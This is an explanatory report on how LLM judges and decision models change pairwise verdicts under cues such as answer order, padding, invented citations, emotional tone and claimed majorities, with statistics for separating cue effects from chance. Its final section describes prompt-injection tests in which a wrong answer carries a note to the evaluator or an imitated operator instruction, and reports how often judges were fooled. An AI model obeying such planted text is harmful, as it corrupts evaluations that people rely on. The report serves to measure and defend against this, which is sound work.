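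Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, and both keep 90 verdicts when a cue appears.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts kept when the original prompt is repeated | 98 | 91 |
| Verdicts kept under the cue | 90 | 90 |
| Consistency rate | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Robustness rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Excess, per 100 verdicts | 8 | 1 |

The robustness rate is the same for both, but the cue affects them very differently. Judge 1 changes 2 verdicts without the cue and 10 with it, so the cue accounts for about 8. Judge 2 changes 9 verdicts without the cue and 10 with it, so the cue accounts for about 1. The excess *E* is this difference between the two shares of changed verdicts:

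*E* = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR.

These numbers match results from Lukassen and colleagues. Jev had Judge 1's rates when the answers were swapped, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B had Judge 2's rates when the prompt mentioned an assistant's favourite food. The same problem arises when two judges are given the same test. Swapping the answers changed 13.9% of the verdicts of Clef, a typed decision model based on Qwen3.8-27B, and 14.8% of Qwen's own. Clef's excess was 14 per 100 and Qwen's was only 6, because Qwen also changed many verdicts on repetition.

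Someone who relies on a single verdict faces ten changed verdicts in 100 with either judge, so Judge 2's low excess doesn't make it a better judge. The excess helps to identify why the verdicts change. Calling Judge 2 several times and taking the majority verdict would remove much of its instability, but Judge 1 would mostly repeat the same biased verdicts.

The excess can slightly understate the effect of a cue because a chance change can undo a change that the cue caused. Let *q* be the share of verdicts that the cue alone would change, and let *r* = 1 − CR be the share that chance changes. There are only two possible verdicts, so if both the cue and chance change a verdict, it ends up where it started. We therefore see a flip only when exactly one of them acts. If they act independently, the share of flips is *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*r*, and subtracting *r* gives

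*E* = *q* − 2*qr* = *q*(2CR − 1).

For example, suppose a judge has a CR of 0.90 and a cue would change 20 of 100 verdicts. Chance undoes about 2 of those 20 changes and causes about 8 among the other 80 verdicts. The total is 18 + 8 = 26 flips under the cue, compared with 10 on repetition, so the excess is 16 instead of 20.

Lukassen and colleagues could have divided *E* by 2CR − 1 to recover *q*, but decided against it. The formula assumes that chance and the cue act independently, whereas both probably act mostly on close calls. Dividing would also magnify the noise in the results of inconsistent judges. Under the independence assumption, *E* is roughly 18% lower than *q* for judges with a CR of about 0.91. The correction would make almost no difference for the six typed decision models that repeat more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the preference data.

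Lukassen and colleagues also show that the excess never overstates the effect, even without independence, as long as chance changes verdicts on perturbed prompts as often as on repeated ones. If *s* is the share of verdicts that both the cue and chance change, then *E* = *q* − 2*s*, which can't exceed *q*. The assumption about chance could fail if a cue moves confident verdicts close to an even split. Chance would then change more verdicts on the perturbed prompts, which would raise the excess even if the cue never reversed the judge's underlying preference. Sending each perturbed prompt twice as well would reveal this.

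In tests where the verdict should change, such as CALM's test with broken reasoning, the error is to keep the verdict. A perfectly consistent judge that noticed every fault would have an RR of zero. If the judge also changed some verdicts by chance, some would return to the original choice, and its RR would be 1 − CR. The excess is the share of kept verdicts above this level:

*E* = RR − (1 − CR) = RR + CR − 1.

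GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 38% of its verdicts when the better answer's reasoning was nonsense, and its CR was 0.97. Its excess was 0.38 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.35, so it overlooked the fault in about 35 more cases per 100 than expected by chance. The excess for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 2 cases per 100.

The direction of the flips offers another check. If flips are due only to chance, a change from answer A to answer B is as likely as the reverse. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses a two-sided binomial test to check whether flips in two opposite directions are equally common. With 20 flips, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time, but one at least as uneven as 18 to 2 only about 4 times in 10,000. This test can miss a cue that pushes different pairs in opposite directions, so it complements the excess rather than replacing it.

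### A large test of fifteen judges

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues used the excess to compare the eight typed decision models and seven LLM judges in their study. Two of the LLM judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had already served as judges in CALM, and the other five were from 2026.

The study used 972 original prompts. In 533 of them, the question has a definite answer, and GPT-4-Turbo had written two responses that reach it, one clearer than the other. The other 439 came from public preference datasets. Each judge received every original prompt twice and each of 13,251 perturbed prompts once, for a total of 15,195 requests. The typed decision models each received this full set in three layouts, which came to 364,680 requests across all these models.

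Nine of the twelve tests follow CALM. Of the other three, one adds citations to the better answer, one adds padding to the better answer, and one adds a note that one assistant identifies as a software engineer. The third is a control for CALM's identity test, which adds notes about identities such as "Female" or "Refugees". The typed decision models changed about as many verdicts after the neutral note as after the identity notes, so the effect came from adding any note. Repeating the same prompt would not have shown this, because it adds no note. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a similar control, adding random 64-character strings to the judge's instructions.

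Ye and colleagues computed one CR for each dataset. Lukassen and colleagues computed a separate CR for each test, using the same prompts as for the RR, so that both rates cover the same questions in the same proportions.

The researchers used a permutation test to check whether an excess could be due to chance. If a cue has no effect, sending a perturbed prompt is the same as sending the original again, so it shouldn't matter which verdict is labeled "repeated" and which "perturbed". For each question, the program shuffles these labels at random and recalculates the excess. After 10,000 shuffles, the *p*-value is roughly the share that gave an excess at least as large as the real one. Because they ran many such tests, some of which would look significant by chance, the researchers adjusted the *p*-values to keep the expected share of false discoveries at 5%.

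A bootstrap gives a 95% interval for each excess. It draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until the new sample is the same size as the original, then recalculates the excess. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the values form the interval. It draws whole questions rather than single prompts because versions of the same question tend to flip together.

An effect can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Of the 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test where the verdict should stay the same, 81 had a significant excess of changed verdicts. If a judge almost never changes a verdict by chance, a few changes can be enough for significance. Lukassen and colleagues therefore called an effect a bias only if the whole interval lay above 5 changed verdicts per 100, and 43 of the 88 did. If the interval included 5, they called the result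 unclear.

The 5-point threshold is a matter of judgment, and the number of biases found depends heavily on it. The median typed decision model was biased in 8.5 of the twelve tests with a 2-point threshold and in 4 with a 10-point threshold. The median LLM judge of 2026 was biased in fewer tests at both thresholds (6 and 3).

Using the excess instead of the RR reversed the comparison between the two kinds of judge. In the eleven tests where the verdict should stay the same, the median typed decision model looked more robust than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight by RR, but in only three by excess. In the test with the remark about food, for instance, the median RR was 0.96 for the typed decision models and 0.90 for the LLM judges. But the LLM judges changed more verdicts by chance, and their median excess was 2 per 100, compared with between 3 and 4 for the typed decision models.

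### Putting the cue on each answer in turn

The harm a cue does depends on which answer has it, as the false citations showed, and so does the robustness rate. If a judge penalizes citations and has already rejected the worse answer, adding a citation to that answer only reinforces its verdict, so the measured robustness is high even if the judge reacts strongly to citations.

The table adds results for other judges and cues. It gives accuracy in percent, and the rows for groups of judges show medians.

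| Cue | Judges | No cue | Cue on worse answer | Cue on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Typed decision models | 66 | 81 | 41 |
| Citation | LLM judges of 2026 | 67 | 89 | 31 |
| Citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59 | 47 | 65 |
| Emotional tone | Typed decision models | 99 | 100 | 42 |
| Emotional tone | LLM judges of 2026 | 97 | 99 | 30 |
| Padding | Typed decision models | 99 | 99 | 94 |
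| Padding | LLM judges of 2026 | 97 | 98 | 85 |
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 | 72 | 95 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to choose the answer with the citation, whereas current judges tend to avoid it.

In Jev's results, the placement of the citation determined the direction of the flips. With the citation on the worse answer, Jev's accuracy rose from 72% to 85%, and 13% of its verdicts flipped. With the citation on the better answer, its accuracy fell from 72% to 42%, and 30% flipped. The change in accuracy equals the share of flips in both cases, so within rounding, every flip in the first case turned a wrong verdict into a right one, and every flip in the second turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

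The rows for emotional tone show a ceiling effect. The judges were right on nearly all of these pairs before the cue was added, so putting a cue they dislike on the worse answer could correct almost no wrong verdicts. With the cue on the worse answer, the median typed decision model had an RR of 0.99 for every tone. With the cue on the better answer, the median RR was between 0.27 and 0.67, depending on the tone. Pooling both placements gives an RR of 0.71, which describes neither case well.

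Some cues need to be tested on only one of the two answers because the direction of their effect is known in advance. A claim in the prompt that 90% of people prefer an answer favors that answer, so Lukassen and colleagues always attached it to the worse one, where it could mislead the judge. A cue such as a citation or padding may raise one judge's opinion of an answer and lower another's, so it needs to be tested on both answers.

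### Reversed correct verdicts and altered copies

Another measure is the share of initially correct verdicts that the cue reverses. It is

#(*yᵢ* = *cᵢ* and *yᵢ*′ ≠ *cᵢ*) / #(*yᵢ* = *cᵢ*).

The share of correct verdicts that a cue reverses measures the cue's direct harm, because it excludes verdicts that were wrong from the start. With a citation on the better answer, Jev reversed about 30 of every 72 correct verdicts, or 42%. This looks more alarming than an RR of 0.70, although both describe the same flips. With the citation on the worse answer, the share was about zero.

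The measure requires reliable labels. It also ignores changes from wrong to right, so a judge that always follows a cue can get a perfect result if the cue favours the better answer. Finally, it needs a correction for chance. Suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 pairs and changes 9 verdicts when the same comparisons are repeated unchanged. Since chance changes go equally often in both directions, about 4.5 of the 9 turn right verdicts wrong. The judge therefore reverses about 6% of its correct verdicts without any cue.

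Another approach is to have a judge compare an answer with an altered copy of itself. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did this with 4,606 answers to safety-related prompts. They altered the copies in ways that don't make the content safer, such as adding an apology at the start or a false source. They then asked 11 judges, all now outdated, which version was safer, and allowed ties. They measured the net win rate, the percentage of comparisons the copy wins minus the percentage it loses, which ranges from −100 to 100. If the copy wins 60 of 100 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 30, its net win rate is 50.

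This test needs no labels, because the right verdict is always a tie. It also shows whether the judge favors or penalizes answers with the cue. But it doesn't show how often the cue would outweigh a real difference in quality, because the two versions are equally good. To test that, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used answers from two different models. They added the cue to all of one model's answers and measured how far that model's win rate moved.

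The two tests gave very different results. When GPT-4 Turbo compared an answer with a copy that had an apology added, the copy had a net win rate of 97, but the same apology moved a model's win rate by only 15 percentage points. For some judges, position had a larger effect when the answers came from different models than when they were copies. GPT-4o showed no net preference for either position when it compared an answer with an exact copy, probably because it recognised the two as identical, but the order of different models' answers moved the win rate by 15 points.

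Net measures can also hide instability. A net win rate of zero could mean that the judge called every pair a tie, or that the copy won half the comparisons and lost the rest. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes when the researchers repeated the test at temperature zero, but the win rate of the models it judged moved by only 0.5% because most of the changes cancelled out.

### How many pairs a test needs

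Several of CALM's tests use only 150 pairs. Suppose that 15 of 150 verdicts flip, a rate of 10%. The standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 150) ≈ 0.0245.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.8 percentage points, so the true flip rate could be between about 5 and 15%. A judge with 10 flips and a judge with 20 could therefore be equally robust. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it to 2.4 points takes four times as many pairs, or 600.

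This formula works poorly when flips are rare. If no verdict flips, it gives a margin of zero, as if the judge were certain never to flip. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson score interval for yes/no results from small samples. For 15 flips in 150 pairs, the interval is 6.2% to 15.8%, and for no flips in 150 pairs, it is 0% to 2.5%.

Small samples are enough to detect large differences. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) gives a margin of error of about 10 points for 100 comparisons, which is enough to distinguish 53% from 99%. Most differences between current judges are much smaller. Most of the tests by Dev and colleagues had ten samples each. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed four of ten with paraphrased essays, which gives a Wilson interval of 17% to 69%.

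The excess is also uncertain because it is the difference between two estimated rates. With 150 pairs, the interval around Judge 1's excess of 8 would run from about 4 to 12, even in the favourable case where every verdict that changes on repetition also changes under the cue. The result would be unclear under the 5-point rule. Jev had the same rates on 439 pairs, and its interval of 6 to 11 was narrow enough for the excess to count as a bias.

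Writing several versions of each cue doesn't replace collecting more questions. In the test with citations on the better answer, Lukassen and colleagues used three citations on each of 150 questions, for a total of 450 prompts. If these were independent, a flip rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. With 150 independent prompts, the margin would be about 7 points. The actual interval for Jev's excess of 29 points was 22 to 36, a margin of 7, so the additional versions hardly reduced the uncertainty.

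It helps to compare two judges on the same pairs and look only at those where their results differ, as McNemar's test does. Across 40 comparisons on an existing benchmark, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that this approach needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than a formula for independent samples. A test may still miss a real difference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a non-significant result on its 400 pairs means "no evidence of effect at n=400", not that there is no effect.

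### A minimal test

A team can test its own judge with about 400 pairs of answers and one cue.

1. **Choose the pairs.** Take them from the task that the judge will actually do, and include close calls. Have people label the better answer where possible. Show the better answer first in half of the pairs.
2. **Fix the setup.** Keep the model version, prompt, layout and temperature the same throughout. Decide in advance how large an excess would matter, for example 5 changed verdicts per 100.
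3. **Send every original prompt twice.** This gives the CR.
4. **Write the cue and check it.** Use something that is likely to occur in real answers. Someone should read the altered answers and reject any where the change affects which answer is better. The open-source tool from Dev and colleagues has a review screen for accepting, editing or rejecting such changes.
5. **Send the perturbed prompts.** Put the cue on the better answer and then on the worse one. If there are no labels, put it on each answer in turn. Do the same with a neutral sentence of similar length as a control, and send each pair once with the answers swapped.
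6. **Include a change that should matter.** Damage the better answer, for instance by breaking its reasoning so badly that the other answer is now clearly better.
7. **Calculate the results separately for each placement.** Report the RR, the CR and the excess, along with the accuracy before and after the cue and the number of flips in each direction. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole questions.
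8. **Read some of the flipped pairs.** If the new verdict seems reasonable, the cue may have changed the quality of the answer after all.

The test takes eight calls per pair: two for the original, one for the swap, two each for the cue and the neutral sentence, and one for the damaged answer. For 400 pairs, that is 3,200 calls. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, these would cost less than $1 with any of the typed decision models and between about $1 and $23 with the LLM judges of 2026. This is cheap enough to repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes. It is also worth repeating occasionally when neither seems to have changed, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

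## What added features of an answer do to verdicts

In 2024, Ye and colleagues ran CALM on six LLM judges and found that strong models did well overall but were still clearly biased in some tests. According to Lukassen and colleagues' description of the results, the judges favored answers with citations, and of the six identity notes, those about women and refugees affected them most. The 2024 rates are hard to compare with newer ones because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds random variation, and Ye and colleagues gave no confidence intervals.

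Lukassen and colleagues retested two of the six judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They also tested eight typed decision models and five LLM judges from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows the excess, in changed verdicts per 100, with the lowest and highest value in each group.

| What changed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | LLM judges of 2026 | Typed decision models |
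|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Famous model name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
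| Remark about food | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
| Identity note | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |
| Neutral note | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Broken reasoning in the better answer | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 to 12 |

The last row counts faults that the judge overlooked, since there the verdict should change.

### Position

LLM judges have improved most on position bias. The two older judges strongly favoured the answer shown first. When an answer was shown second instead of first, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it about 40 percentage points less often and GPT-4o about 22 points less often. The five newer judges had no clear preference for either position.

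All eight typed decision models were biased by position, but not in the same direction. Five favoured the second answer, most strongly Tev1, which chose an answer 17 to 19 points more often when that answer came second. Solar Decide and D1 favoured the first. Perplexity Decider changed 8 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, but the changes in each direction cancelled out, so it chose each position as often as before.

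Lukassen and colleagues' conclusion that position bias has almost disappeared from current LLM judges holds for their prompts, but other results are less reassuring. In their test, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, and about 9 of those 15 percentage points were due to chance. In Subramanian's test on JudgeBench, the same model changed 29%. JudgeBench pairs are decided by which answer is correct, and Subramanian asked only for a verdict, while Lukassen and colleagues had their judges write a short explanation first. Either difference could have affected the rate. Subramanian also did not repeat the generative judges' calls, so it is unclear how much of the 29% was due to chance.

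### Padding

GPT-4-Turbo padded answers by adding sentences that were on topic but redundant. In one pair, the question is what a pen costs if it is $1 cheaper than a magazine that costs half as much as a $4 book. The better answer reaches $1 in three plain sentences. The padded version describes the magazine as "interestingly enough" half the price of the book and gives the pen's $1 price twice.

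Padding either answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it, but it makes the five 2026 LLM judges less likely to. All five were biased in this test and chose the better answer 10 to 19 percentage points less often when it was padded. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell the most, from 94% to 75%.

CALM pads only the worse answer, which the newer judges had rejected in nearly every pair even before it was padded. Testing padding only on that answer would have made these judges seem almost unaffected by it.

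The typed decision models reacted less. Jev, Kev-4B and D1 were biased against the better answer when it was padded, while Clef Flash still favored padding in either answer.

The penalty is harder to defend because the other answer in these pairs is rarely very clear. In the pair about the pen, the other answer is written in slang and ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude". A judge that now prefers this answer rates wordiness as worse than slang, which is at least debatable.

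Current judges seem to recognise and penalise repetitive padding, but extra detail and presentation can still bias their verdicts. Subramanian measured this bias on RM-Bench, which pairs better and worse answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 points less accurate when the worse answer was the more elaborate one than when the better answer was. The gap was 19.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and between 12.9 and 33.1 points for the typed decision models.

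### Citations

For the citation tests, GPT-4-Turbo invented a book, a web address or a quotation to support an answer, and Lukassen and colleagues appended it in parentheses. Some of these citations are absurd. One question asks for the last step in a description of a bird growing up. The worse answer, that the bird leaves its nest, came with an invented quotation in which Nelson Mandela praises that sentence as a metaphor for autonomy.

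Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with a citation. GPT-4o chose them 13 to 14 points less often. The 2026 judges chose them even less often, by 14 to 36 points when the citation was on the worse answer and by 32 to 39 points when it was on the better one. Since GPT-4o already disfavored citations, the shift from favoring them to disfavoring them is not simply a difference between the judges of 2024 and those of 2026.

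Quotations changed the most verdicts. When the better answer had a quotation, the median typed decision model kept 65% of its verdicts, compared with 76% for a book and 78% for a web address. The median 2026 LLM judge kept 59%, 60% and 69%, respectively.

Subramanian found large effects with other judges. Adding invented books or web addresses to the worse answer changed 27% to 33% of every generative judge's verdicts, including those of Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Invented quotations gave similar figures, but almost all of those rewrites had failed the content audit. Reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.6 changed about a third of its verdicts without it and just under 30% with it. Kev-4B changed fewer verdicts than any generative judge, at 24% for books and 17% for web addresses.

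These rates are higher than in the other study, where the median 2026 LLM judge changed 21% of its verdicts when books and web addresses were cited in the same position. The citations may explain part of the gap. Subramanian used the ones in CALM's released data, most of which seem to belong to other questions, while Lukassen and colleagues generated new ones for each answer. Subramanian also did not repeat calls, so the 27–33% includes changes due to chance, and does not report which way the verdicts moved. The citation was on the worse answer, so if the judges were avoiding citations, many of these flips corrected a wrong verdict.

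Neither study used real, relevant citations, so it is unknown whether honest answers pay the same penalty.

### Majorities, model names and irrelevant notes

Some cues leave both answers unchanged and add a claim about them elsewhere in the prompt. The majority test adds a sentence after the two answers saying that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people think the worse one is better.

The 2026 LLM judges mostly ignored claims about which answer most people preferred. One question to an AI assistant was how far it is from Paris. The better answer explained that an AI has no physical location, and the other was "I am not sure". Claude Sonnet 5.5 was told that 90% of people preferred the second answer. It mentioned the claim in its explanation, dismissed popularity as a measure of accuracy and chose the first.

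Five of the eight typed decision models were biased by the same sentence. The clearest evidence comes from Perplexity Decider and Clef, because both are versions of Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen had an excess of 6 per 100, while Perplexity Decider had 26 and Clef had 27. Something about turning the language model into a decision model made the claim more persuasive. The cause could be the additional training, the form of the request, the way the verdict is read out or the absence of a written explanation, but the experiment can't separate these.

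A larger claimed majority changed more verdicts. The median typed decision model kept 87% of its verdicts when the claimed share was 60%, and 80% when it was 90%. The same increase lowered the percentage kept from 93% to 89% for the median 2026 LLM judge, from 86% to 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and only from 93% to 92% for GPT-4o.

The layout of the request can also change the effect. When the claim was in the same block of text as the answers, it raised the probability Clef assigned to the worse answer by an average of 0.26. Putting the claim in a separate field reduced that increase to 0.07 for Clef, but the increase for Jev grew slightly, from 0.17 to 0.20.

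Model names had a weaker effect on most judges. Lukassen and colleagues replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" throughout the prompt, giving the worse answer the name of a strong current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer the name of an old one, such as Llama-2-7B. Kev-4B and Tev1 were affected most, and each chose the worse answer 13 points more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts were sensitive to the labels, with an excess of 10, but showed little sign of favoring the famous name, which it chose only 1 point more often than before.

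Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the answer with the famous name 10 points more often, but its excess was only 6, with an interval of 3 to 10, so the result is unclear. The excess can understate an effect when a judge's verdicts often change by chance, which may have happened here. No other 2026 LLM judge moved towards the famous name by more than 1 point.

The remark about food changed few verdicts. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only 2026 LLM judge with a bias in this test, at 7 per 100, and no typed decision model had one.

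Most typed decision models reacted to identity notes about as much as to the neutral note. Kev-4B was an exception, with an excess of 9 for identity notes and 5 for the neutral one. The differences between groups that stood out in 2024 have also disappeared. The median judge of either kind kept 94 to 96% of its verdicts for all six groups. Lukassen and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of fairness, because identity in real text shows through names, dialect or subject matter, which a single artificial sentence does not test.

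The neutral note is a useful baseline for the other notes but a less useful one for padding and citations, because it comes after both answers, while padding and citations are part of an answer. Lukassen and colleagues did not append an equally neutral sentence to an answer itself, so their results don't show how many verdicts a harmless addition there would change.

### Emotional tone and apologies

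Emotional rewrites reversed more verdicts than any other cue. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping their length and conclusion. In one example, the task is to find the combined price of a $100 car and another that is 40% cheaper. The angry version of the better answer opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" but still gives the correct total of $160.

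When the better answer had such a tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Accuracy fell much further for some judges, from 94% to 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 99% to 22% for Kev-4B. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least affected of the fifteen judges, falling from 87% to 71%.

The next table gives the percentage of verdicts that judges kept for each tone of the better answer. The first two rows are medians from Lukassen and colleagues, and the others are results from Subramanian, who did not test a cheerful version of the better answer.

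| Judge | Cheerful | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed decision models, median | 67 | 31 | 38 | 27 |
| LLM judges of 2026, median | 56 | 25 | 20 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | – | 42 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | – | 31 | 14 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | – | 21 | 9 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | – | 21 | 31 | 18 |
| Kev-4B | – | 7 | 40 | 14 |

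Even a cheerful tone made the better answer lose a third or more of its verdicts, so the judges were reacting to more than rudeness or gloom. Reasoning helped GPT-5.6 a little, by 4 to 10 points depending on the tone. The two studies agree closely, but both took their rewrites from CALM's released data. They show that many different judges react to these particular texts, which is weaker evidence than the same result with new rewrites would be.

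An added apology can instead help an answer win. In the safety comparisons by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, GPT-4 Turbo gave copies with an added apology a net win rate of 97, so the copies must have won at least 97% of the comparisons and lost at most 1.5%. Refusals of dangerous requests often begin with an apology, so a judge may have learned to associate apologies with refusals. The result doesn't conflict with CALM, where judges rated sad or fearful answers less favorably, because those judges compared answers on helpfulness and accuracy, and the effect of the same words can depend on the criterion. The apology test is now old, and neither Lukassen and colleagues nor Subramanian tried apologies on current judges.

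### What human labels would settle

The objection that the emotional rewrites also made the answers less clear matters because the better answers in these pairs are better mainly in style. The worse ones often use slang or pompous language. For example, in a pair of answers about a trip to the zoo, the worse one uses the phrase "an elongated duration of ambulation" where the better one says that the walk is longer.

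The better answer may no longer be better once it is full of sarcasm or dread. If so, some of the fall from 99% to 42% is due to outdated labels rather than mistakes by the judge.

The pattern of flips fits this suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Lukassen and colleagues estimate that the prompt accounts for 90% of the variation in the LLM judges' flips under emotional tone. Some rewrites flip almost every judge and others almost none. This could happen because only some rewrites damaged the answer, or because every judge disliked emotion and some rewrites were more emotional than others.

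Human readers could test whether the judges are biased by judging the same pairs. One group would see the original answers and another the rewritten ones, with no hint of which answer is meant to be better. If readers still preferred the rewritten answer where the judges had switched away from it, the judges would be biased. If most readers also preferred the other answer, the judges would be responding to a real loss of quality. If readers split evenly, neither verdict would be clearly wrong. Each pair would need several readers, since people often disagree about such answers.

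Human readers may also dislike an angry answer that is perfectly clear, so human labels would not settle whether tone should count. It probably should when evaluating a customer service assistant, but not in a test of arithmetic.

### Are newer judges less biased?

Newer LLM judges are clearly less biased than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Whether they are less biased than GPT-4o depends on the measure.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | LLM judges of 2026 |
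|---|---|---|---|
| Biased tests out of 12, threshold of 2 per 100 | 10 | 7 | 6 (median) |
| Biased tests out of 12, threshold of 5 per 100 | 7 | 4 | 4 (median) |
| Biased tests out of 12, threshold of 10 per 100 | 5 | 2 | 3 (median) |
| Mean excess, all 12 tests | 14.0 | 8.7 | 8.6 to 11.3 |
| Mean excess, without the position test | 12.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 to 12.1 |
| Mean excess, CALM's nine tests only | 16.8 | 9.2 | 7.1 to 9.7 |

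(The last two rows are averages of the rounded figures for each test, so they are approximate.)

GPT-4o shows bias on slightly more tests than the typical 2026 judge at the lowest threshold, the same number at the middle threshold and slightly fewer at the highest. Its mean excess over all twelve tests is lower than that of four of the five newer judges and about the same as that of Qwen3.8-27B. Without the position test, its mean excess is lower than that of all five.

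The comparison reverses again in the last row. In the nine tests that follow CALM, four of the five newer judges have a lower mean excess than GPT-4o, and only GPT-6.1 Sol has a higher one. The three tests that Lukassen and colleagues added include padding and citations on the better answer, where the newer judges' tendency to penalize both makes their verdicts worse. So newer judges will look like an improvement on a benchmark that places these cues only on the worse answer, but not on one that tests both placements.

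A plain average also treats every cue as equally common. Every pairwise comparison has an order, but few real answers are written in a fearful voice or include a quotation about birds from Nelson Mandela. For ordinary evaluations, the large drop in position bias probably matters more than the increases elsewhere, though padding is common enough to be a concern. The comparison includes only two judges from 2024, and the newer judges differ in their reasoning and temperature settings, so it can't establish a general trend.

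The typed decision models are somewhat more biased than the LLM judges released in the same year, with a median of 11.5 changed verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 9.7. Most of the gap comes from position, claimed majorities and famous names. The two groups are about equal on tone, and the decision models are more tolerant of padding. The decision models also differ widely from one another. Solar Decide has the lowest mean excess of all fifteen judges, at 7.8, though its inconsistent verdicts make that figure less certain. Kev-4B has the highest of the decision models, at 13.4.

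## What happens when added text addresses the judge

An answer can also contain text meant for the judge. For example, the answer that picks 3.11 might end with a claim that someone has already checked it. A human examiner would see that the claim is in the candidate's handwriting and give it no weight. But a language model reads the instructions and the answers in one stream of text, separated only by marker lines or field names. If it loses track of these separators, it may take the claim as guidance on how to judge instead of as part of the answer it is judging.

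*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines a model's ability to keep the two apart and gives a way to estimate it from the model's outputs. Keeping them apart is awkward for a judge, because it has to read both untrusted answers closely to compare them. It also can't dismiss every claim of correctness, since a good solution to a maths problem may well end by saying that a check confirms the result.

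Text addressed to the judge is a cleaner test of robustness than padding or an angry tone. Adding a claim that a wrong answer is right doesn't improve the answer, so a judge that switches to preferring that answer has made a mistake.

### Notes attached to the wrong answer

Subramanian took 150 items from JudgeBench and 150 from LLMBar and added text to the incorrect answer in each. The text was a note to the evaluator claiming that the answer had passed a check, an imitation of an instruction from whoever runs the judge, or a plain claim by the answer's author that it was right. Every judge had instructions to ignore claims about grading inside the answers, and each verdict combined judgments made with the two answers in both orders. The table shows the percentage of initially correct verdicts that each kind of text reversed, for the five generative judges and seven of the 14 typed decision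 models.

| Judge | Note to the evaluator | Imitated instruction | Plain claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 2.3 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 77.3 | 42.8 | – |
| DReX-Max | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| d1-ultra | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
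| pplx-decider 1.2 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Clef | 17.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 23.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Kev-4B | 32.2 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Mercury-Decide | 49.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The note to the evaluator reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of correct verdicts for the four larger generative judges. It reversed 0% to 4.7% for five of the decision models, which is statistically indistinguishable from the results for those four judges. It reversed 16.7% to 49.0% for the other nine decision models and 77.3% for the small generative model Qwen3.5-4B.

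The lowest rates depend on very few verdicts. The 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 is a single reversal. DReX-Max had no reversals among roughly 260 correct verdicts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Random variation between runs explains little of the high rates, at least for Jev and Mercury-Decide. When Subramanian sent 50 ordinary JudgeBench requests twice, both models made the same choice every time.

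Subramanian concludes that this is mainly a weakness of small judges. The design of the decision models, which answer in one pass without reasoning, does not seem to be the main cause. Qwen3.5-4B, which writes its verdicts as text, lost more than twice as large a share as Kev-4B, a decision model built from the same base model.

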